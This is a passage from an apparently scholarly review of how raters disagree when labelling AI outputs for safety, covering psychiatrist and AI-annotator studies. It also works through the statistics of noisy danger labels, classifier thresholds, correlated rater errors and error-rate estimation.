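### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested, with three certified psychiatrists, whether ordinary raters disagree because they lack expertise. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) produced 90 replies each.

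The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising on other examples. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written which reply, and scored all 360 replies on eight five-point scales. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater and each psychiatrist's average score:

| What they rated | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
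|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of potential harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |

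All eight ICCs are below 0.40, which is poor by a common convention. Even averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would give a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the scale.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about most others. Their scores differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.60 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.60 on hallucinations, 0.57 on self-harm and 0.46 on ADHD. Seven of the ten replies they disagreed about most concerned suicide or self-harm. These figures combine all eight scales, so they include disagreement about warmth and disclaimers as well as about danger.

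Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour and concluded that the three had different clinical approaches. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and accepted a harmless reply even if it did little to help. Rater B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never seek help. Rater C put cultural context first, and thought that a chatbot that knows nothing about a user's circumstances must state its limits clearly.

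The raters' approaches explain their scores for boundaries well. Rater C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 92% of all replies a 2. Rater A was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, which further training could not resolve.

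The wording of the scale suggests a simpler problem, which is that no score fits a reply that has no disclaimer but does not overstep into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role, which supports C's reading, and a score of 2 is for a reply that both lacks a disclaimer and oversteps. A and C seem to have been looking at replies that fit neither score much of the time. All three could have agreed on the factual question of whether a reply contains a disclaimer. Whether it needs one is a question of values, and the form could have included a separate item for it.

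The two harm scales are the part of the study closest to judging nearness to danger, but they are harder to interpret. On the printed scale, a 5 means that no harm is foreseeable, but Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores to mean that C saw the most harm, and cite this as evidence of a consistent, demanding approach. The psychiatrists had the printed descriptions on screen as they rated, so it is more likely that C saw the least danger in the replies and B saw the most. If so, the three clinical approaches explain the harm scores much less well.

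If the psychiatrists used the printed scale, they also rated the average reply near its safe end. An ICC is low when nearly all the cases are similar, much as kappa is low when danger is rare. The ICCs of 0.16 and 0.19 therefore show only that one psychiatrist's harm score is a poor basis for ranking replies as good as these, and psychiatrists might still recognise a plainly dangerous reply.

The psychiatrists also barely distinguished the severity of the harm from its likelihood, and their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.91. Asking about them separately, as in the aviation method, is of little use if raters answer both questions from the same general impression.

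A study of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, cannot show how common such disagreement is. Only one psychiatrist represented each approach, so the study cannot separate the effect of the approach from that of the individual. None of them scored the same reply twice, so some of the scatter may come from a rater's own inconsistency, although that would not explain why A's average score was half a point higher than C's. The psychiatrists were interviewed after the ratings and may have given reasons they had not used when scoring. Jafari and colleagues reasonably present the result as an existence proof and ask for other panels to repeat it.

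### AI annotators and their implicit policies

AI companies increasingly use language models to label content for safety, and their labels conflict too. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five models from two families label chatbot replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances as safe or unsafe. The replies came from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Two models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the replies, depending on the pair.

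The researchers did not have anyone relabel the dataset, but they extrapolate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if a new group of people relabelled its roughly 30,000 items. They add that the actual number is likely to be higher, because earlier work found that people disagree more than AI annotators do.

For a larger version of the same dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that crowd workers agreed on 81.68% of safe-or-unsafe labels. If this is the agreement between two workers on the same item, a new worker would change about 18% of labels, or about 5,500 out of 30,000. That supports the estimate of 3,000 to 6,000 but not the suggestion that people would exceed it. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers all 14 of the dataset's harm categories and the AI figure covers only one.

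Since workers labelled about 55% of the items unsafe, agreement of 81.68% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63, far higher than the alpha of 0.17 in DICES. The two projects used different conversations, questions and raters, so the gap has no single obvious cause. Still, it shows that agreement is not always low when people judge AI replies.

Oesterling and colleagues were mainly interested in why annotators disagree. Instead of asking for reasons, which people often report inaccurately, they tried to infer each annotator's implicit policy from the labels. The method has three steps:

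1. A language model reads the dataset and lists concepts relevant to safety, such as "ammunition". After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 483.
2. Software tags each text with the concepts that it mentions, about ten on average, without judging whether the mention is harmful.
3. For each annotator, the researchers fit a simple model that predicts the label from the tags. It assumes that a text is safe unless certain concepts, or combinations of concepts, make it unsafe.

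The researchers can then compare two annotators by listing the rules that appear in one model but not the other. As a test, they told one AI annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. As expected, the first annotator's distinctive rules were all about drugs and the second's were all about weapons.

On the drugs and weapons replies, the rules inferred by the simple models predicted the AI annotators' labels correctly 71% to 83% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 80% to 90% of the time, so another annotator's labels were often a better predictor than the rules. The rules can therefore help suggest where two annotators differ, but someone should check those suggestions against the actual texts.

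The researchers also applied the method to the human raters in DICES and compared each rater's rules with those that fitted the experts' labels. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's last reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic.

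Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as a failure to follow instructions, and the other two as gaps in the policy, which did not specify how a chatbot should deflect. The rating form may have partly caused the first pattern, because the screen highlighted the last reply, while Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as being about whether the conversation contains harmful content. Oesterling and colleagues also appear to have included all 123 raters, even the 19 whom Aroyo's team had rejected for poor work.

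### Is disagreement an error?

Researchers usually resolve conflicting labels by taking a majority vote or an average. This treats disagreement as error around a correct answer and assumes that most of the error will cancel out. Aroyo, Prabhakaran, Jafari and their colleagues object that raters often disagree because their values, experience or training differ. On their view, a majority vote discards what the minority knew, and an average may represent a position that nobody holds.

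A clear rule and a majority vote should remove most disagreement if it is random error. *BabelSafe* (2026) partly tests this. Ten people judged each item in a multilingual safety dataset, and each saw the specific rule the item might break. On AI replies, individual raters matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time and the majority matched it 82.7% of the time. If every rater had the same chance of a mismatch on every reply, independently of the others, the majority would have matched about 89% of the time. Voting helped, but some replies must have divided the raters, or led them to disagree with the label, for a shared reason. A language model produced the labels, so the raters may have been right in some of those cases.

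A majority vote can be wrong even when raters can check the relevant fact. In *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people judged AI-generated images and could explain their ratings in comments. One image showed a sleeping man covered in red. The prompt, which raters could read, had asked for red paint, but they marked the image as violent 28 times and as not harmful only four times. One comment described a man covered in blood, mistaking what the image was meant to show. A majority vote would have made that mistake the official label. Telling raters to check the prompt would work better than adding more raters.

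But some raters who chose "violent" knew the image showed paint and expected other people to take it for blood. Comments from people who did see blood suggest that this was a good prediction. Raters who misread the image also chose "violent", so the label alone is not enough to tell the two groups apart.

Wang and colleagues reduced this ambiguity for the overall harm score by asking raters both how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Every ethnic group, and both men and women, gave higher scores for harm to others. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. If a form asks only "How harmful is this?", two raters with the same opinions can give different answers because one is thinking of other people.

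The raters also considered things the form did not mention. Some treated a distorted face as a technical flaw, and one took it as a sign that the person was in pain. Harm scores were higher and agreement was slightly lower when comments expressed disgust or a concern to protect others. A third of the raters left no comments, so the comments are a selective sample.

Disagreement is most worth treating as information where there is no fact to check. The psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, which average to 3.16. On the printed scale, a 3 means that the reply has a partial disclaimer and is still a little too directive. A thought the replies were mostly fine, and C thought they lacked an essential warning, so the combined average describes neither opinion. Because C gave nearly every reply the same score, including C's scores would lower all the replies' averages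 by about half a point but have almost no effect on which replies ranked highest.

Even so, people with different values can agree on labels. A company that runs a chatbot can require every reply about mental health to include a disclaimer, and psychiatrists who think the rule unnecessary can still apply it. Their labels would then agree because they were following the company's decision, much as incident reviewers agree once they have learned each other's conventions.

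Many disputes involve both facts and values. In one DICES conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most Millennial raters called this unsafe, while Gen X and older raters were more accepting. Raters can check whether the Earth is flat and whether the chatbot said it was, but they cannot determine from facts alone whether a chatbot has a duty to correct a user. The difference between the generations is weak evidence of different values, because each group had only about 30 raters and a few votes could have changed its majority.

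A form could separate error from real differences between raters by asking first what the reply said and then whether it was acceptable. Disagreement about what the reply said would mostly be error, which the researchers could correct. If raters disagreed about whether it was acceptable, that would more likely reflect a real difference, especially if they gave the same answers a few weeks later. Neither DICES nor the psychiatrist study reports repeat ratings by the same raters.

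Jafari and colleagues also recommend sending the most disputed replies to a person for review, instead of averaging their scores. This makes sense under either theory of disagreement. The reviewer can correct the label if a rater misread the reply, or refer a real conflict to whoever sets the policy.

### Offence and danger

Much of this evidence is about offence or taste, and it applies only loosely to judgments of danger. When people rate how offensive a post is, researchers are partly trying to measure their reactions, so if only half of them take offence, neither half is wrong. This applies to the ratings of social media posts and many of the image ratings. Most of the Reddit disputes are about community rules or faulty filters.

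Danger is different because the consequences do not depend on the raters' opinions. A reply that gives a user a lethal dose is dangerous even if all the raters like its tone. Three sets of results come closer to measuring danger: the AI annotators' labels for replies about drugs and weapons, the psychiatrists' two harm scales, and the DICES questions about serious and immediate harm. These are still judgments of what might follow from a text. The users in the psychiatrists' study were imaginary, so nobody could find out whether a reply would have led to harm, and none of the replies can count as a near miss.

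The low agreement in DICES does not establish how well people recognise danger, because the combined label treats a celebrity endorsement and an immediate threat to life the same way. Aroyo and colleagues published the answers to each question separately, so other researchers can calculate alpha for the harm questions alone. They would also need to report how often raters answered "yes", in case immediate danger was rare.

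## How labelling errors change a classifier and its threshold

The harm labelling errors do to a safety classifier depends on how often raters err and in what pattern. We can work out most of this harm using the imaginary rater from earlier, who labels 10,000 states, 100 of them dangerous, and misses 30% of the dangerous states and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones.

### What the classifier learns

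Take a group of states that look the same to the classifier, and let p be the share of them that are truly dangerous. Raters miss a share m of dangerous states and wrongly flag a share f of safe ones. "Danger" labels then come from the dangerous states that raters catch, which make up (1 − m)p of the group, and from the safe states that they wrongly flag, which make up f(1 − p). A classifier that fits the labels perfectly gives the group a score equal to the sum:

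score = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p

For our rater, the score is 0.02 + 0.68p. A state that is certainly safe scores 0.02 instead of 0, and one that is certainly dangerous scores 0.70 instead of 1. The rater labels 268 of the 10,000 states dangerous, 70 of them correctly, so the average score is 0.0268.

The formula needs three assumptions. Raters must err at the same rate on every dangerous state, and at the same rate on every safe one. There must be enough labels to estimate the share of "danger" labels in each group. And the classifier must learn that share rather than memorise individual labels.

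If m and f add up to less than 1, the score rises whenever p rises, so the classifier still ranks states in the right order. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this for a broad family of labelling errors. The trouble starts when someone has to choose a cutoff. Suppose a robot's sensors can sort the 10,000 states into three kinds:

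| Kind of state | Number | Truly dangerous | True probability | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Doubtful | 900 | 27 | 0.03 | 0.040 |
| Alarming | 100 | 64 | 0.64 | 0.455 |

Many classifiers use a cutoff of 0.5 by default, but a learned score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of (0.5 − 0.02) / 0.68, or about 0.71. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives this shift. The robot never stops, because the alarming states fall below the cutoff even though they are more likely than not to be dangerous.

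The same labels would do no harm if the sensors could tell safe from dangerous perfectly. Safe states would then score 0.02 and dangerous states 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would classify every state correctly, and the classifier would be more accurate than the rater whose labels trained it. Random labelling errors matter most where the sensor readings leave doubt about whether a state is safe.

### What a miss costs

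A cutoff of 0.5 makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Let C_miss be the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Not intervening has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This rule is part of cost-sensitive learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* sets out the general theory. The form given here assumes that correct decisions incur no loss and that an intervention always prevents the harm.

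If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the intervention threshold is 1 / 100, or 0.01. But the learned score never falls below 0.02, so a system that compares it with 0.01 will intervene on all 10,000 states. It raises 9,900 false alarms, which is 9,900 units of harm if each counts as one unit. A system that never intervened would miss 100 dangers at 99 units each, which is also 9,900 units, so using the classifier is no better than never intervening.

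Putting the threshold through the same formula as the probabilities fixes this, giving 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.01 = 0.0268. With this threshold the robot stops for the doubtful and alarming states, catching 91 dangers with 909 false alarms. The 9 dangers it misses add 891 units of loss to the 909 from false alarms, for a total of 1,800.

The corrected threshold equals the share of states labelled dangerous, 268 in 10,000, because the true threshold equals the base rate. These two are equal because a miss is treated as 99 times as bad as a false alarm and there are 99 safe states for every dangerous one. Menon and colleagues show that when they are equal, anyone can set the threshold from the labels alone, without knowing m or f. They also show that this is essentially the only case where that is possible if the error rates can take any values.

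For other costs, the threshold depends on estimates of m and f, and when danger is rare the estimate of f must be very accurate. Suppose engineers set the threshold at 0.0268 because they believe f is 2%. If f is really 3%, every state scores at least 0.03 and the system again intervenes on everything. If f is really 1%, the system intervenes only when the true probability of danger reaches about 2.4%, more than twice the intended 1%. The estimate of m matters less. If raters really miss 50% of dangers instead of 30%, the effective threshold rises only from 1% to 1.4%.

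Equal error rates do not remove the problem. If m and f are both 10%, the score is 0.1 + 0.8p, which passes 0.5 exactly when p does. But a threshold of 0.01 is now even further below the lowest score, which is 0.1. *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (2019) makes the general point that labelling errors at equal rates are harmless when the classifier's two kinds of mistake are equally bad, but not when one is worse than the other.

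### Three independent raters

The usual way to improve labels is to collect several for each state and take a majority vote. Suppose three raters with our rater's error rates label every state, and err independently. A majority misses a dangerous state if at least two raters miss it, which happens with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. It wrongly flags a safe state with probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. The table compares this with other rules for combining the votes, where a false alarm costs 1:

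| Who must say "danger" | Dangers missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single rater | 30 | 198 | 26% | 228 | 3,168 |
| At least one of three | 3 | 582 | 14% | 585 | 850 |
| At least two of three | 22 | 12 | 87% | 33 | 2,150 |
| All three | 66 | 0 | Nearly 100% | 66 | 6,504 |

Majority voting removes nearly all the false alarms but only about a quarter of the misses. Two raters rarely make the same mistake by chance when the error rate is 1 in 50, as it is for false alarms, but they often do when it is 3 in 10, as it is for misses. If a project reports only how many false alarms voting removed, readers may therefore learn little about the dangers it still misses.

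If a miss is far worse than a false alarm, one vote out of three should be enough to act on. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested how much the required number of votes matters, using 174,384 votes by 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Averaged over a range of weightings for the two errors, majority voting had a loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number of votes to suit the weighting accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the loss to 52.50. Also allowing for the models' tendency to err together reduced it to 50.77.

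Voting helps more when the labels are used for training. With majority labels, the learned score of a safe state falls from 0.02 to 0.0012. A threshold of 0.01 on the score then corresponds to a true probability of 0.011, which is close enough to need no correction. But a threshold of 0.5 still corresponds to 0.64, because the majority still misses a fifth of the dangers.

### Raters who share a bias

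All of these gains depend on raters making independent errors. Suppose each rater still misses 30 dangers and raises 198 false alarms, but all raters share half of each kind of error, so they all judge the same 15 dangerous states safe and the same 99 safe states dangerous. The remaining errors are independent.

| Raters, by majority vote | Dangers missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
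| One | 30 | 198 | 26% |
| Three, independent errors | 22 | 12 | 87% |
| Three, half of errors shared | 22 | 102 | 43% |
| A very large number, half shared | 15 | 99 | 46% |
| Any number, all errors shared | 30 | 198 | 26% |

The shared false alarms undo most of the improvement in the flags. They affect only 1% of safe states, but that is 99 states, about as many as there are real dangers. Adding a thousand more raters would not remove them. *Odds Law* (2026) states as a theorem that, as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases on which a shared influence makes each rater more likely to be wrong than right. If a shared influence makes raters less accurate but still more likely to be right than wrong, adding raters reduces errors more slowly but still works.

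A unanimous vote can also be weaker evidence of danger than a split vote. In the half-shared example, all three raters flag the same 146 or so states, but only 32% of these are dangerous because they include the 99 shared false alarms. Of the states that exactly two raters flag, 91% are dangerous. Real panels may not behave this way, but a reviewer who sees only the votes cannot rule it out.

Statisticians often express shared error as a number of effective votes. If n raters' errors have an average correlation of r, their average vote varies as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent raters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that judged how one sentence bears on another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 effective votes. When all nine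 agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently. Using models from different companies hardly helped, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.5 effective votes for ten open-weight models.

Human raters did better in Kohli's comparison, where ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. But Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so any error that most people share counted as correct, and the human figure is probably too high. The tasks also didn't involve danger.

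Effective votes are also only a rough guide to accuracy. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that panels with the same correlation between pairs of voters can have very different majority accuracies. Calculating a limit on accuracy therefore requires an assumption about how the errors are related. Li and Hai assume that each rater's impression combines a shared component and an individual one, both normally distributed. If impressions have a correlation of 0.60, about what they measured between AI models from different families, a majority vote of unlimited raters who each miss 30% of dangers would still miss about 25%.

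### Errors near the boundary

Raters are more likely to mislabel a borderline state than an obvious one, which breaks the assumption that m and f are the same for every state. Suppose that a pass between two aircraft is dangerous if they come within 100 feet, and that raters judge the distance by eye with a standard error of 20 feet. Raters miss 31% of passes at 90 feet but fewer than 1% at 50 feet. If they overestimate as often as they underestimate, a cutoff of 0.5 still works, because they label half the passes at exactly 100 feet as dangerous.

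If raters see every gap as 20 feet wider than it is, they flag half the passes at 80 feet, so the classifier puts its boundary there and lets through passes between 80 and 100 feet. More labels from the same raters would only locate the wrong boundary more precisely. The simple correction doesn't fix this either. If the raters' average error rates are again 30% and 2%, the formula recommends a cutoff of 0.36, which moves the boundary only to about 87 feet. The right cutoff is 0.16, but nobody could work that out from the average error rates.

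Labelling errors that depend on how a state looks can even reverse the classifier's ranking of which states are more dangerous. Suppose 5% of noisy, crowded situations are dangerous, and raters wrongly flag 40% of the safe ones and miss 10% of the dangerous ones. A classifier trained on these labels learns a score of 0.425 for such situations. Suppose also that a slow sensor fault is dangerous 20% of the time, but raters miss 80% of the dangerous cases and flag only 1% of the safe ones. Its learned score is 0.048. The classifier therefore scores the crowded situation about nine times as high, although it is a quarter as dangerous, and changing the threshold cannot correct that order.

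*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves that in the worst case a classifier's extra error cannot fall below an amount proportional to the rate of such labelling errors. *Label Noise* (2024) proves that ordinary training, which ignores the errors, comes close to the best guarantee possible. Both results concern the worst case among all the patterns of error they allow, so engineers who know something specific about the errors, such as that raters overestimate distances, can do better by using it.

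The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates that when 3.5% of labels are wrong, a classifier loses about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy if the errors are random and 1.3 points if they fall between easily confused options. Both figures are interpolated between training runs, so the exact ratio between them is uncertain.

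### Estimating error rates without the answers

Engineers can correct for m and f only if they know them, and they usually have no record of which states were truly dangerous. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addressed this problem for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Its method is one of the latent class models mentioned earlier, which estimate raters' accuracy from agreement alone.

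Two raters do not provide enough data for this, but three do. Their labels can form eight patterns, which yield seven independent proportions for the seven unknowns (the base rate and two error rates for each rater). The method starts with a guess at the answers, for instance the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Treating the current probabilities as correct, estimate the base rate and each rater's error rates.
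2. Treating those rates as correct, recalculate the probability that each state is dangerous.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. With three of our independent raters, the second step would end with a 0.03% probability of danger for a state that nobody flags, 3.2% for one flag, 79% for two and 99.8% for three. These probabilities are more useful than a majority vote because they can go directly into the cost rule. If the threshold is 1%, a single flag is enough to exceed it.

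*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the method with majority voting in simulations with twelve raters. When the raters differed only in ability, the method recovered about 3 percentage points more of the true labels. The gain was 9 to 11 points in a simulation where error rates differed between the two classes, as they do for our rater. However, two of the twelve raters in that simulation were also deliberately unreliable.

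The method assumes that each case has one true answer, that each rater's error rates are the same for all cases of the same kind, and that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. Users of the method must also assume that the raters are better than chance, because the labels would fit equally well if every true answer were reversed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that two raters can be enough if the cases fall into two groups with different base rates and the raters have the same error rates in both. The assumption of one true answer suits danger better than offence. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) argues that the method is a poor fit for chatbot conversations on which raters sincerely disagree.

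A shared bias does the most damage because it makes the raters look more accurate than they are. For the three raters who share half their errors, the method fits the seven proportions exactly with a base rate of 1.8% (the true rate is 1%), a miss rate of 6.5% (truly 30%) and a false-alarm rate of 1.0% (truly 2%). It would also assign a probability of over 99.9% that a state flagged by all three raters was dangerous, when only 32% of such states are.

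Kohli saw a milder version of this with the nine language models. On one of the sentence tasks, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, while a simple majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. The method did best on another task, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which gives each case its own difficulty so that errors can cluster on hard cases. But when Kohli allowed for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, most of the gap remained.

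Checking some of the labels against better evidence is more reliable. An expert who examined 50 of the states that all three raters flagged would find about 34 of them safe, which is enough to reveal the problem. The expert must not share the raters' bias, and should also examine some states that nobody flagged. Dangerous states are much harder to find there, because in our example they make up only about 15 in 9,500.

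### Training that allows for the errors

Once engineers have estimates of m and f, they can correct the training as well as the threshold. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. Natarajan and colleagues replace the usual loss with one that is right on average. Write L_danger for the loss if the state is dangerous and L_safe for the loss if it is safe. The corrected losses are:

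- for a "danger" label: [(1 − f) L_danger − m L_safe] / (1 − m − f)
- for a "safe" label: [(1 − m) L_safe − f L_danger] / (1 − m − f)

For our rater, a "danger" label counts as 1.44 L_danger − 0.44 L_safe, and a "safe" label as 1.03 L_safe − 0.03 L_danger. The rater labels a dangerous state "danger" 70% of the time and "safe" 30% of the time, so the average for that state is L_danger, the same as if the rater had made no mistakes.

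The same idea can correct a simple count. Each flag counts as (1 − 0.02) / 0.68, or 1.44 dangerous states, and each unflagged state as −0.02 / 0.68, or −0.03. For 268 flags and 9,732 unflagged states, the total is 100, which is the true number of dangerous states, but the calculation does not identify them. The correction also adds scatter, and the rater's random errors alone give this total a standard error of about 22. A wrong value of f is worse. If the rater wrongly flags only 1% of safe states and the engineers assume 2%, the estimate is about −46 dangerous states.

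Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler method that keeps the ordinary loss but weights the two labels differently. For our rater, "danger" labels would get a weight of 0.64 and "safe" labels 0.36, which restores the cutoff that a classifier trained on true labels would use when both mistakes are equally bad. In a test on artificial data, their methods were over 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels wrong. The guarantees assume that the error rates are known and depend only on the true class, though in practice the researchers tuned the rates by trial on held-out data. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to mistakes that differ in seriousness and to rare classes, both of which apply to most danger labels.

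Later work has focused on estimating the error rates. Menon and colleagues estimate them from the classifier's scores, since the lowest possible score is f and the highest is 1 − m. This requires some states that are certainly safe and some that are certainly dangerous. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) adapts the correction to deep networks with many classes, and its method also requires "perfect examples" of each class. The robot with three kinds of state has no perfect example of danger. The classifier's highest score there is 0.455, so the engineers would conclude that raters miss 54% of dangers, when they actually miss 30%. The lowest score gives an f of 2.1%, which is nearly right, so a low intervention threshold would still work reasonably well.

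*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) uses Dawid and Skene's model to estimate the probability that each label is right, and weights the training loss by that probability. In the paper's experiments, this method clearly outperformed Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss. Like Dawid and Skene's model, the method assumes that raters err independently.

Large networks can also memorise wrong labels instead of averaging them out. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers that had fitted at least 99% of their wrong labels. Estimates based on the classifiers' predictions recovered at most 6% of the true error rate, while estimates based on how each training example affects the network's internal settings recovered 54% to 96%. Removing the suspect examples and retraining raised accuracy by up to 47 percentage points.

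Engineers can also leave the classifier unchanged and recalibrate its scores, so that 80% of the states scored at 80% are dangerous. Hanada and Futami tried this on census income data with simulated raters. The scores were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points before recalibration. Adjusting them to match the raters' average labels raised the error to 9.2 points, while adjusting them to labels corrected for estimated error rates reduced it to 0.8. On another dataset, one of the three methods that used corrected labels increased the error. A system that uses the cost rule needs accurate probabilities, because ranking states correctly does not show which ones exceed a 1% chance of danger.

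### Errors in the test labels

Engineers usually test a classifier on labels from the same raters who labelled its training data. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses the word "risk" for a classifier's error against the truth and "disagreement rate" for its error against faulty labels. The two can differ widely. Suppose a perfect classifier flags exactly the 100 dangerous states, and engineers test it on our rater's labels:

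| Classifier | Accuracy on the rater's labels | True accuracy | Dangers truly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 97.7% | 100% | 0 |
| Never flags anything | 97.3% | 99.0% | 100 |
| Copies the rater's every mistake | 100% | 97.7% | 30 |

The imitator scores highest on the test, and the perfect classifier scores barely better than one that does nothing. The perfect classifier also appears to miss 198 of the 268 states labelled dangerous (74%), but those 198 are in fact safe.

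The AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous state scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A perfect classifier would have an AUC of only 0.63 on our rater's labels, according to a formula that Menon and colleagues prove. A classifier whose true AUC is 0.90 would get 0.60, so the perfect classifier would still score higher, but by 0.03 instead of 0.10. Using majority labels from three independent raters would raise the perfect classifier's AUC to 0.93, so extra raters are especially worthwhile for the test set.

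Random errors can only shrink such differences. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI models that handle images, makes the same argument about a gap it measured. It adds that errors related to the classifier's own score could enlarge the gap. The imitator in the table is an extreme case of this.

Faulty test labels can also make a strict safety target useless. Suppose a company requires its classifier to catch 95% of the states labelled dangerous. Even a classifier that ranks states perfectly would catch only 70 of those 268 states by flagging every real danger, because the rest are safe states labelled dangerous by mistake. To reach 95%, it would also have to flag about 93% of the safe states. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) develops a way to keep particular kinds of true error under a limit when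 the labels are noisy. Most earlier corrections aimed only at overall accuracy.

Developers of safety classifiers have begun to check their test labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that its developers re-examined 1,420 cases in which their classifier disagreed with the benchmark. They decided that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its classifier's apparent errors to ambiguous or wrong labels. The developers may well be right, but an audit of disagreements cannot find a dangerous prompt that both the classifier and the benchmark label safe. It therefore tends to make the classifier look better than a check of all the labels would.

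In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people re-judged prompts from another safety dataset, WildGuardMix, selected without regard to whether a classifier had got them wrong. They agreed with the original label on 72.5% of prompts, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. The new labels may be wrong too, but these results give no reason to assume that benchmarks mostly exaggerate danger.

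Label errors can also inflate a reported improvement. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used one AI judge to find 252 cases in which safety training had turned an unsafe reply into a safe one. A second AI judge rated 246 of the new replies safe, but found a change from unsafe to safe in only 146 cases, because it also rated most of the other original replies safe. Part of this shortfall is predictable, because selecting cases that a judge labelled unsafe before training and safe afterwards also selects cases in which it mislabelled a safe original reply as unsafe. Those cases will seem to improve even if the training did nothing.

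## Systems trained on human warnings and interventions

Engineers can collect danger labels by having a person watch a machine and stop it whenever it is about to do something unacceptable. Each stop labels a state as dangerous, and each moment without a stop implicitly labels one as safe. A safety classifier can then learn from these labels to make the same stops without the person. How well this works depends partly on why people step in, since they also do so for reasons other than danger.

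### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

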